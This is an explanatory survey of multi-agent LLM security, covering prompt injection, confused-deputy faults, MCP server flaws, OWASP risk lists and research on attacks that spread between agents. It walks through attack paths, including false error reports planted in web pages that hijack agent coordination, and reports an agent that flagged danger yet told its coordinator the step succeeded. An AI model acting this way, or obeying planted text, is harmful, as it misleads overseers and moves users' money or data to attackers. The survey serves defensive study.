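# Security of multi-agent LLM systems: classical application security and AI-specific safeguards across the lifecycle

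## How a multi-agent system is built and what an attacker wants from it

A multi-agent LLM system is software in which two or more AI agents work on a task together. A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a very large amount of writing, that takes text as input and produces text as output. An agent is an LLM that ordinary software runs in a loop, so that it can call tools (such as a search, a database query or an email sender) and act on the results. Securing these systems draws on application security, the decades-old practice of protecting ordinary programs, and on the newer study of attacks against machine-learning models.

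Official bodies mostly treat agent security as an extension of existing practice. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks, because AI systems run on the same hardware, software and networks as other systems. The US standards agency NIST is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, and its *COSAiS Use Cases* lists single-agent and multi-agent systems as separate cases.

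### The loop inside an agent

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Its example is a user who asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet.

The software around the model, known as the runtime, waits for an event such as a message or a scheduled trigger, and checks that the sender may talk to the agent. It then builds a list of messages that starts with the system prompt, followed by the user's request. The system prompt contains standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and anything relevant from memory (here, where the user lives). The runtime sends the list to the model, and the model returns text. If that text has the form of a tool call, say a request to the weather service, the runtime runs the tool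 and appends the result to the list. It then sends the longer list back to the model, which might next call the spreadsheet tool. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit.

The model produces text and doesn't access files or the network itself. The runtime turns some of that text into actions, using whatever permissions it has, so the runtime is a natural place for checks.

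The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of web pages all enter the message list as text. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), explains that the model has no separate channels for data and instructions. Text meant as data can therefore work as an instruction. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions in this way. The injection is direct when the attacker types it in as a user of the system, and indirect when the attacker plants it in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Indirect injection often harms the user, who has usually done nothing wrong.

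### What joins the agents together

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, counts a system as multi-agent if it has at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared state, joint decisions or delegated actions. Counting models is therefore a poor way to tell whether a system has several agents. Five agents may all run on the same model, and a single agent may contain separate planning, criticising and checking steps.

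Most such systems have a coordinator, which is an agent or ordinary program that splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Many also have shared memory, where any agent can write notes that later agents read. Memory is meant to outlive the conversation that produced it, but this also makes it dangerous. Pirch and colleagues point out that errors or planted text can survive when a runtime condenses old conversations to save space.

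A retrieval index is a searchable collection of documents. When a question comes in, the software finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's context, the text that the model receives as input. This technique, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), lets a company change the information available to a model without retraining it. A code runner is a tool that executes programs the model has written.

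Two open standards have become common ways for agents to reach all these things. One, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects agents to tools and data sources. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between a host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application that contains the agent; it keeps the full conversation, handles the user's consent and enforces security policy. Each client inside the host talks to exactly one server, and each server offers some capability, such as access to a database. A server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to see the whole conversation or the other servers. This design principle holds only as far as the host enforces it.

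In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits and released a version in which each request is self-contained, carrying its own protocol version, client identity and capabilities. Tool names are now in the request's headers, so a gateway can authorize a call without reading the body. A server that needs to keep state between calls can issue a handle, which the model holds in its context alongside everything else there and passes back as an argument.

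Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents with other agents, including those from other vendors. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks to it with no person in between. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. Ghumare (2026) warns in *A2A v1.0* that almost everything in the 2025 guides, including Ghumare's own, is now wrong in its details.

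### Boundaries and permissions

A trust boundary separates parts of a system that do not deserve equal trust, so data and requests that cross it have to be checked. Pirch and colleagues, who study open-source assistants that run on a user's own machine, place one boundary between the outside network and the agent, a second between the agent's core software and the resources the model can reach directly, and a third in front of the file system. They found that in many of these assistants the model, tools, memory and file access all operate at the same level of trust, so nothing enforces the boundaries between them.

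In access control, a principal is a user, agent or service that a system can identify and give permissions to. Yang and colleagues use the word slightly more loosely, for any participant in a multi-agent system. The two meanings coincide if every agent has its own identity, which ASD's ACSC recommends, with separate cryptographic keys or certificates for each agent.

Least privilege is the rule that each component gets only the permissions its task needs. ASD's ACSC illustrates it with a hypothetical procurement agent. For convenience, its owners give the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and review its permissions only at the start. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments. The agent has become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them.

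### One invoice, from inbox to bank

Consider a company that pays its suppliers with the help of five agents. Accounts staff give instructions to the coordinator through a chat window.

| Agent | Job | Least access that would do |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Splits the work, assigns it, combines the answers | Messages to the other four |
| Reader | Opens supplier emails and PDFs | Read access to one mailbox |
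| Records agent | Queries the database of orders, suppliers and payments | Read-only queries on those tables |
| Analyst | Writes and runs Python to check figures | A code runner without network access |
| Payments agent | Schedules transfers and sends email | Transfers to accounts on file, email to known suppliers |

All five agents share a notes store and a retrieval index of contracts. This is convenient but questionable under the rule of least privilege, since the payments agent has no obvious need to read either. The division of work among the agents resembles the "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator" roles that ASD's ACSC suggests for separating duties. But in the same guidance, ASD's ACSC tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and scheduling bank transfers is neither.

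An honest supplier emails an invoice for 400 cartons at €16 each, a total of €6,400. Yang and colleagues name six kinds of transition at which something can cross a boundary in a multi-agent system, and this invoice goes through all six.

1. The email arrives, and the runtime puts its text and the text of the attached PDF into the reader's context. This is admission, the boundary between the outside world and the system. The company can check the sender's address, but a thief may have taken over the supplier's mailbox, so a familiar address does not make the text safe.
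2. The reader extracts the amount, the due date and the bank account and sends them to the coordinator. This is message transfer, across the boundary between one agent and another. The message comes from the company's own agent, yet every value in it comes from the supplier.
3. The reader also saves a short note about the invoice. Here the information crosses into shared state, where it can reach any agent that opens the notes store, next week or next year. Yang and colleagues call this state propagation.
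4. The coordinator asks the records agent for the matching order. The model proposes a query, and the runtime passes it through an MCP server to the database. This crosses the boundary between model and tool, and the query runs with the records agent's authority. The answer crosses back the other way and becomes part of the model's context.
5. The analyst fetches the agreed price from the contract index. Stored documents now enter an agent's context. They feel internal, but suppliers drafted some of them.
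6. The analyst writes a few lines of Python to multiply 400 by 16 and compare the total with earlier invoices. The code runner executes them, ideally in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. Text has just become a running program on the company's computer.
7. The coordinator combines the answers and settles on payment. Yang and colleagues call this collective commitment. No data enters from outside at this point, but several separate findings turn into one decision, and the decision is only as good as their independence. If the analyst took its figures from the reader's note, the agreement between the two is worth much less than it looks.
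8. The payments agent schedules €6,400 to the account on file and emails the supplier a confirmation. Money and text both leave the company, so this is a transfer of authority into action, and the hardest step to undo.

The remaining kind of transition, detection and intervention, happens alongside the others. The runtime keeps a log, and accounts staff can cancel a transfer until the bank executes it.

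Only the reader opened the email, but parts of the supplier's text reached the coordinator, the notes store, the analyst and the payments agent. This is how the system works when nothing has gone wrong.

### What an attacker could want, and from where

The obvious target in this system is money, which an attacker could steal through a transfer to the wrong account or a payment for goods that nobody delivered. Attackers may also want the prices, contracts and bank details in the database and the index. Yang and colleagues add that the prompts, the tools and the layout of the system can themselves be worth stealing. Code execution is usually a means to something else. An attacker whose program runs in the analyst's code runner may gain a foothold on the company's machines, and from there could reach more valuable targets than the invoices.

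An attacker can gain lasting influence by planting a note or contract that keeps shaping decisions after someone has deleted the original email. To cause disruption, an attacker can simply flood the system with requests until its computing budget runs out and real suppliers go unpaid.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' objectives more abstractly, into breakdowns of availability, violations of integrity, compromises of privacy, and misuse. Misuse means getting around the owner's restrictions on what a model may produce. Disruption falls under availability, theft of data under privacy, and both a false payment and a planted note under integrity. Misuse matters less in an invoice system, because few attackers want forbidden text from it.

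How far an attacker gets depends a good deal on where they start, and Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting points. The attacker may control only outside content, such as an email they send or a PDF they write. They may have a user account, for instance through a clerk's stolen password, and instruct the coordinator directly. They may control one of the agents, which is a particular worry where A2A brings in agents that other companies run. Or they may control part of the shared infrastructure: the coordinator, the notes store, the software that routes messages, or the monitoring.

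A threat model, the written statement of which attacks a system should withstand, has to cover more than the attacker's starting position, because attackers in the same position can have different capabilities. For example, an attacker who can rewrite the notes store is a much more serious problem than one who can only read it, although both have reached the infrastructure. Yang and colleagues ask for the attacker's position, capabilities and persistence, and for the party and the property under protection. "A stranger who can send any number of emails must not be able to change the account that receives a payment" is a decent threat model because somebody can test it, whereas "The reader must resist prompt injection" is not much of one.

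Threat models also differ on whether to trust the language model. Pirch and colleagues treat it as completely untrusted, much as an operating system treats a user who might fall for a phishing email. They want the protections around the model to hold even when an attacker controls its output. On this view, every tool call in the invoice example crosses a trust boundary, even if no attacker influenced it.

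### The stages of a system's life

Some attackers act long before the first invoice arrives. Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks during a model's training from attacks after its deployment, and note that different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. ASD's ACSC divides its advice into designing, developing, deploying and operating. A company that buys its model and gathers its own documents has reason to split the work further, into six stages:

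- Design settles which agents exist, which tools each one holds, where the checks go and which actions need a person's approval.
- Model choice and training covers the selection of a model, usually from another firm, and any further training on the company's own examples. Somebody who can tamper with training data or with the model's parameters does the damage here.
- Data supply means the contracts in the index, the records in the database and whatever else the agents will read.
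- Building produces the prompts and the code, and brings in MCP servers and other people's software packages.
- Deployment connects the system to real mailboxes and bank accounts and hands out the credentials. ASD's ACSC advises doing this in phases, with access and autonomy growing as the operators learn the system's limits.
- Operation takes in monitoring, updates and the response when something goes wrong.

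The lifecycle stages don't follow a strict order. New contracts enter the index every week, long after deployment, and when a vendor retires a model, the company has to choose another while invoices keep arriving.

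## Which older software vulnerabilities return in agent systems, and where the comparison fails

For decades, attackers have broken into websites and databases through a fairly small set of programming faults, most of which have well-tested fixes. The same faults now appear in the tools and servers that agents use, where some of the fixes work unchanged and others solve only part of the problem. Nobody has found an equivalent fix for prompt injection.

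### SQL injection and prompt injection

Programs use SQL to query databases. Suppose a supplier's website has a box for an order number, and its code builds each query by pasting the contents of the box into a line of SQL. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a number can change what the query does, because the database receives a single string with nothing to mark which part the visitor typed.

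The fix is a parameterised query, which works in three steps:

1. The program sends the database a query with a gap where the order number will go.
2. The database parses the query. Its grammar settles which words are commands, and the gap can only hold a value.
3. The visitor's text goes into the gap. Even if it contains SQL commands, the database just compares it with the stored order numbers, because the parsing is already over.

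A language model has no counterpart to the second step. The runtime joins the system prompt, the user's request and the supplier's invoice into one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the model computes the next token from all of them. Developers can put markers around the invoice and tell the model to treat everything between them as data, but the markers and the instruction are also tokens in that sequence. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such markers useful engineering that does not create a hard security boundary.

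*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that comparing the two is dangerous because it leads people who know web security to expect the same kind of fix. Inside a model, "there is only ever 'next token'", so prompt injection may never go away as SQL injection mostly has. The article advises teams to make attacks less likely and less harmful, and to consider not using an LLM where they can't tolerate the remaining risk. It also warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

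*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) draws the comparison more readily, grouping prompt injection with buffer overflows (data spilling into memory that controls the program), SQL injection and cross-site scripting (a stranger's text running as a script in someone else's browser). Programmers controlled the older faults mainly by changing the structure of their systems, rather than by getting better at recognizing malicious input. The paper's table of what fixed each fault lists prompt injection as "open".

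Parameterised queries still protect agent systems when the model supplies only values. In the invoice example, the records agent could have a tool that passes an order number as a parameter to a fixed query. If the agent writes whole queries instead, the model also supplies the commands, and parameterisation can't stop malicious ones. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) gives the example of an agent that reads a malicious product description while summarising a catalogue and then deletes the table. The database parsed that command correctly, but read-only access would have blocked it.

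### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, described in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked only that the compiler had permission to write there, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

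Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare first added a system call for choosing between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use a particular object. With capabilities, a user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file. Ordinary users have no capability for the billing file, so they can't pass one on.

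Agents reproduce the fault easily. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a coding assistant that holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a code-hosting site. The token leaks to a less privileged coordinator when one agent hands a task to the other, and a stranger's request to the coordinator then makes a private repository public. Hardy's remedy is useful here because a token that worked for only one repository and one kind of change would have prevented most of the damage.

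However, it carries over only partly. Tymshare's compiler had separate code for writing statistics and for writing debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A model has no such separation. When the payments agent proposes a transfer, it may be acting on an instruction from accounts staff, a sentence in the supplier's PDF, or both, and the runtime cannot reliably determine which. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

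David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges drop to that party's. An agent that has read a supplier's email could then do only what the supplier may do. This is safe but makes agents less useful, because an agent that reads a supplier's invoice could not also pay it. Information-flow control, which labels data by origin and uses the labels to decide which actions to block, is meant to recover some of this usefulness.

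### Too much privilege

The rule of least privilege is older than most of the software it now applies to. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits it to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Two years later it was among eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper:

- **Economy of mechanism:** keep the design small and simple enough to check.
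- **Fail-safe defaults:** refuse access unless a rule allows it. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders can't use to get in.
- **Complete mediation:** check every access to every object.
- **Open design:** don't rely on attackers' ignorance of how the system works.
- **Separation of privilege:** require two parties for a dangerous action.
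- **Least privilege:** give each program only the powers its job needs.
- **Least common mechanism:** share as little as possible between users who don't trust one another.
- **Psychological acceptability:** make protection easy enough that people use it correctly.

The invoice system follows several of these principles poorly. All five agents share one notes store, which goes against least common mechanism. A single agent schedules transfers, although separation of privilege would call for a second approval.

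Enforcing least privilege on an agent is routine, because the database or the runtime refuses a forbidden request regardless of what is in the model's context. Deciding which permissions to grant is harder. A reviewer can read a conventional program's source code and list the operations it may perform, but an agent chooses its tools at run time. Pirch and colleagues give the example of skills, which are written descriptions of how to carry out a task. The same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the context. Owners are therefore tempted to grant every permission an agent might need. They could make the agent ask for permission each time, but people who see too many requests start approving them without reading them.

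Even well-chosen permissions leave room for misuse. Sotiropoulos describes a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items". An attacker tricks the agent into treating current records as old, and the agent deletes them with permissions it legitimately holds. OWASP, which publishes lists of common software risks, has therefore added a principle of "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains this as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. An agent that drafts a payment for a person to release has less agency than one that sends it, although both may see the same data.

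### Model output that reaches a shell, a file or a browser

Web programmers have long treated outside text as untrusted until they have checked it or encoded it for its destination. For example, before a program displays a comment on a web page, it converts characters that a browser would interpret as code. In an agent system, the text often comes from the model. It can look like internal data because the company's own system produced it, but it may contain values an attacker supplied.

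Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, searched for this fault in 39,884 open-source repositories of MCP servers. They traced whether a tool's arguments could reach a dangerous function without an adequate check, and then confirmed each suspected flaw by getting an agent to trigger it. They found 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and 67 had received numbers in the public CVE catalogue when they wrote. All belonged to three familiar kinds:

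- In command injection, an argument becomes part of a command for the shell, the program through which a computer runs typed commands. The fix is to escape the argument, so that the shell reads it as plain text.
- In path traversal, a file path leads outside the folder that the tool should use. The fix is to work out the path's true location before checking it.
- In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an argument determines which address the server contacts. The fix is to validate the address.

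These fixes carry over fully because none of them depends on the model. An escaped argument is harmless whether it came from an attacker or a model error.

The count works out at fewer than three flaws per thousand repositories, but Sun and colleagues looked only for these three kinds and left out flaws in authentication and configuration. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports that repairs take a lot of work and that maintainers respond slowly. It proposes adding security guidance to the tool descriptions that the model reads, so that the model avoids dangerous arguments. This may help someone who has to use an unrepaired server, but it's a poor substitute for fixing the code because it works only if the model follows the guidance.

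Sun and colleagues also excluded tools whose purpose is to run arbitrary commands. The old fix, escaping, does not help with these tools. The analyst in the invoice system, for example, is supposed to write Python programs and have them run. Escaping a program would turn it into inert text, so the company can only limit what the program can access.

### Requests to the wrong address

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is especially relevant to agents because much of their work involves fetching things. In the classical version, a website loads an image or document from any address a user enters. An attacker enters the address of a machine inside the company's network, and the web server, which is already inside, fetches a page the attacker couldn't reach directly. Programmers defend against this by checking each address against an approved list, refusing internal addresses and limiting the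 server's network access.

*MCPGuard* (2025) lists SSRF among the common flaws in MCP servers, and a published case (CVE-2025-5276) affected the Markdownify server. An attacker can exploit such a flaw by influencing the text from which the model takes the address to fetch, without contacting the server.

The classical fix still works fully where a tool has a few known destinations. The payments agent, for example, needs to reach little besides the bank. An agent that browses the web is harder to protect because it must visit addresses that nobody listed beforehand. The tool can still refuse internal addresses, but a public address that an attacker controls looks like any other, and a request to it can carry private data out of the company.

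### Missing authentication

Some MCP servers do not authenticate callers. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live servers on the internet, 40.55% of which let anyone use their tools without credentials. Most of the unprotected servers they inspected were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, that exposed more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

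This is a very old mistake, and the history of MCP may help explain it. The first specification, in November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate callers. A March 2025 revision introduced OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets users give one service limited access to their account at another without sharing a password. Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. The sample wasn't random, because all 119 let new client programs register automatically and the researchers had to leave out 316 others protected by strict company access controls. The average OAuth server may well be more secure.

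Agents that exchange messages need the classical fix, authenticating every caller, as much as servers do. Authentication establishes which agent sent a message, but not where that agent got the contents. The reader agent's message to the coordinator may have a valid signature and still contain a thief's bank details.

### The case for treating agents like operating systems

Because so many of the faults in the code around the model are familiar, the model may be just one more component to contain. Pirch and colleagues make the best argument for this view, and they treat the model as entirely untrusted. They compare the model to a user, the agent's runtime to the kernel (the core of the operating system), and tools to the system calls through which a user requests something from the kernel. A kernel keeps users out of other people's files however careless they are. Similarly, developers can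 build the rest of an agent system properly without first fixing the model's tendency to be deceived.

Pirch and colleagues tested the idea on four open-source assistants. OpenClaw, the original, had over 360,000 GitHub stars by May 2026. IronClaw is a rewrite that prioritizes security, Nanobot is a deliberately small version, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a restricted environment. They mostly used the recommended default settings but turned on Nanobot's optional sandbox. They ran sixteen attacks, in which the attacker was either a person with permission to message the agent or the supplier of a malicious skill. An attack counted as successful if it worked within three tries. The table omits attacks that did not apply to a given assistant.

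| Protection tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled tool interface | 2 of 2 succeeded | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Isolation between users and between skills | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Tamper-resistant logs and audits | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
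| All attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

The sandboxing row is good evidence for the analogy. OpenClaw doesn't use a sandbox by default and stopped none of the five attacks, while the other three assistants stopped nearly all of them. Most of the failures also support the analogy. Every assistant gave one user's secret to another user and sent unrequested messages to outsiders. An operating-system designer would recognise both as missing access controls. Pirch and colleagues conclude that combining the protections already present across the four assistants would improve security without new research.

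The results also depended on the model. The main tests used Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model. When Pirch and colleagues repeated them with GPT-5.5, only five of the sixteen attacks on OpenClaw still worked without further adjustment, while successful attacks on IronClaw fell from seven to six. OpenClaw relied on the model to refuse attacks, and a determined attacker might have made some of the failed ones work again by rewording them. IronClaw's results barely changed because its protections sit outside the model.

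### The case for a new kind of fault

An operating system keeps a deceived user within the user's permissions, but it doesn't stop a deceived accounts clerk from paying a fraudulent invoice, because paying invoices is the clerk's job. Similarly, if a planted sentence makes the payments agent treat undelivered goods as delivered, the agent sends money to an approved account through an approved tool, and every check passes. The agent's owner can't simply stop text from influencing what the agent does, because that influence is what makes it useful. On this view, following instructions found in content is a new fault, and the older methods contain the damage without removing the cause.

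Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give the argument a mathematical form. A model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the word "pay" gets the same vector whether it came from accounts staff or from a supplier. Imagine an ideal observer who sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether its source was trusted, with even odds beforehand. The lowest possible error rate is

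error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how well the two sources can be told apart. It is 0 when their representations follow the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, the observer is wrong 1% of the time. That would be excellent for a spam filter. It's much less comforting against an attacker who can choose the text and look for cases that fall within the 1%.

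The theorem depends on an assumption by Pant and colleagues that some overlap remains in later representations. The overlap is obvious for the initial vectors, but later representations also reflect position and context. The theorem shows only that mechanisms inside such a model can't guarantee perfect protection, so a model could still resist nearly every attack in practice. It also doesn't cover systems in which an external policy engine decides on tool calls. Adding such an engine is much the same remedy as the one Pirch and colleagues propose.

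Testing agent systems also differs from testing older software because a model can respond differently to the same input. Once a programmer has parameterised a query, repeated attempts at SQL injection all fail for the same reason, but one failed attack on a model proves little. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from 2025, under indirect injection in coding tasks: attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. A company that tested each case once would therefore have badly underestimated its risk. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, attackers with a hundred attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so some cases seem to resist even repeated attacks.

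The two positions differ more on how much safety the defenses provide than on which defenses to build. Pirch and colleagues accept that there is no robust way to separate instructions from data inside a model, and that some agent abilities remain insecure by design. Their experiment makes a strong case for doing the operating-system work first, because so much of it remains undone. But it can't show that a fully protected agent would be safe with a company's bank account, because the agent may be authorized to make a harmful payment.

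### The OWASP lists

Two OWASP catalogues give these problems common names. OWASP (2025) published one of them, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 specialists. Its entries are coded ASI01 to ASI10. The launch announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, cites a real incident or demonstrated attack for six of the ten entries. The four without one include insecure communication between agents (ASI07) and cascading failures (ASI08), the entries most specific to multi-agent systems.

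The second list covers LLM applications more broadly. OWASP (2026) released the latest edition in August 2026 and says it draws on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which was sixth in 2025. Improper output handling has dropped from fifth to last, but a low rank on a general list doesn't justify skipping the fix, especially one as simple as escaping an argument.

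The lists mix causes with consequences, so their entries match the classical faults only roughly. Sensitive information disclosure can result from any of these faults. Unbounded consumption is close to classical denial of service, and the supply-chain and poisoning entries mostly concern components and data that were unsafe before they entered the system. Cascading failures, rogue agents (ASI10), misinformation and people's misplaced trust in agents (ASI09) have no close counterpart among the faults below.

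| Classical fault | Classical fix | Form in an agent system | Does the fix carry over? | Closest OWASP entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | Parameterised queries | A tool pastes a value from the model into a query | Fully if the tool fixes the query; not at all if the model writes it | ASI02 Tool Misuse; Improper Output Handling |
| Data treated as instructions | Separate commands from data before processing | Prompt injection, including planted text in memory or retrieved documents | Not at all inside the model; outside controls limit the damage | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack; ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning; Prompt Injection; Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
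| Confused deputy | Capabilities | An agent uses its own authority to serve an attacker's text | Partly: narrow tokens help, but the model can't reliably tell whose request it is serving | ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse; Excessive Agency |
| Excess privilege | Least privilege | An agent holds every tool it might need | Partly: enforcement works, but tools chosen at run time make the right grant hard to predict | ASI02; ASI03; Excessive Agency |
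| Unsafe handling of output | Escape, encode or check text for its destination | Model text reaches a shell, file system or browser | Fully for values; not at all for code that the agent is meant to run | ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution; Improper Output Handling |
| Server-side request forgery | Check addresses and restrict the network | The model picks an address from text that an attacker wrote | Fully for known destinations; partly for open browsing | ASI02; Improper Output Handling |
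| Missing authentication | Authenticate every caller | Open MCP servers; messages between agents without proof of the sender | Fully for the caller's identity; it doesn't vouch for the content | ASI03; ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication; Sensitive Information Disclosure |

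## How an attack passes from one agent to another

In the invoice system, no agent can both open strangers' emails and make payments. This protects the company only if a stranger's text can't reach the payments agent through the agents in between. Researchers have shown since 2024 that it often can. It is less clear how much of the danger comes from having several agents, because few experiments have compared them with a single agent doing the same work.

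### Five routes

Text that has influenced one agent can influence others by five routes, and one attack may use several of them.

- Messages carry text directly. The coordinator reads the reader's summary, so an instruction that survives the summary reaches the coordinator too. *Prompt Infection* (2024) introduced planted text that replicates itself, because each agent that reads it copies it into its own messages.
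- Shared memory passes text on later, through notes that outlast the email they came from.
- Delegated authority turns one agent's request into another agent's action. The reader can't move money, but it can influence the coordinator, which can ask the payments agent to move it.
- Routing determines which agents see a task. An attacker who gets the coordinator to skip the analyst has removed a check without changing anyone's permissions.
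- Group decisions combine several answers into one. Yang and colleagues cite an attack in which every report was true, but together the reports led the group to a false conclusion.

### How a valid handoff goes wrong

Suppose a thief who controls a supplier's mailbox sends an invoice with a new bank account. The reader agent accurately reports that, according to the invoice, the supplier has changed banks. The coordinator asks the payments agent to update the account and pay, and the payments agent does so because it takes instructions from the coordinator. Anyone who inspected a single message would find a genuine sender and a reasonable request.

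The path as a whole is invalid because information about origin, purpose and scope was lost along the way. The reader restated the email without identifying its source, so a stranger's claim looked like a colleague's finding. The coordinator then treated the extracted details as grounds for changing a record, although they had not been extracted for that purpose. The original task was to pay one invoice to an account on file, but its scope grew to include deciding which account that should be.

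A rule enforced outside the model that allowed transfers only to accounts on file would stop this theft, provided no agent could edit the file. Some researchers also propose delegation tokens that carry the user's original purpose and limits from agent to agent.

Yang and colleagues therefore describe an attack as a path from the attacker's starting position, through the boundaries it crosses, to the failure of the system. Here the thief controls only outside content. Text from that content enters the system, passes between agents and becomes an authorized action, resulting in an authorization failure. A defence that blocks one step protects the company only if the attacker has no other path.

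### The early demonstration

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested this kind of path on the open-source frameworks AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. The paper names the attack control-flow hijacking because the planted text changes which agents the system calls and in what order.

The attack exploited the status reports a coordinator uses to check whether each step has worked. When an agent reports an error, the coordinator looks for another way to finish the task. The researchers put false error reports in web pages and files. The agent that opened the page or file passed the report on as if it described the agent's own work, and the system then ran the attacker's code, which would have given the attacker control of the computer. The system failed to separate outside content from information about its own progress.

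The table gives success rates for an attack that began with a malicious web page. Each rate for a single model comes from 60 attempts.

| Framework | Coordinator | Success with GPT-4o | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | Magentic-One, which keeps a record of progress | 58% | 33–88% |
| AutoGen | Selector, which picks the next agent without such a record | 65% | 38–98% |
| AutoGen | Round-Robin, which calls agents in a fixed order | 73% | 60–100% |
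| Crew AI | Default | 62% | 43–62% |
| MetaGPT | Data Interpreter | 90% | 2–90% |

The attack often worked. Triedman and colleagues report average success rates of 45% to 64% across models, but a simple average of their rates for individual models gives 49% to 77%. Small changes in how the attack was delivered could also make a large difference. Against MetaGPT with GPT-4o, it succeeded 90% of the time through a web page but only 8% through a local file.

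The models seemed much safer in the comparison tests. GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it directly, and three older prompt-injection templates succeeded at most 1% of the time. A refusal by one agent didn't always protect the system. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a warning not to execute it, and the code-running agent then executed it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the danger and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the coordinator, which told it to go ahead.

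These runs show that one agent's refusal offers little protection if the other agents work around it. They don't show how much the handoffs added to the overall success rate. The false error reports may simply have been more persuasive than the older templates, and Triedman and colleagues did not test them on a single agent with all the same tools. They distinguish their attack from indirect prompt injection because it targets coordination between agents, although it also fits the usual definition of that term.

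Other researchers soon found similar weaknesses. In July 2025, the security company Trail of Bits released a set of demonstrations with *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*. Some defences use a model to check whether each message serves the user's original goal. *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, from the same group as the first study, reports attacks that evade these defences.

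*OMNI-LEAK* (2026) examines leaks through a coordinator and finds that access controls on the database don't prevent them. It also shows why a low success rate can be misleading. If one in 500 attempts succeeds and each person in a company of 100 makes one exposed request per day, the company could leak sensitive data within five days.

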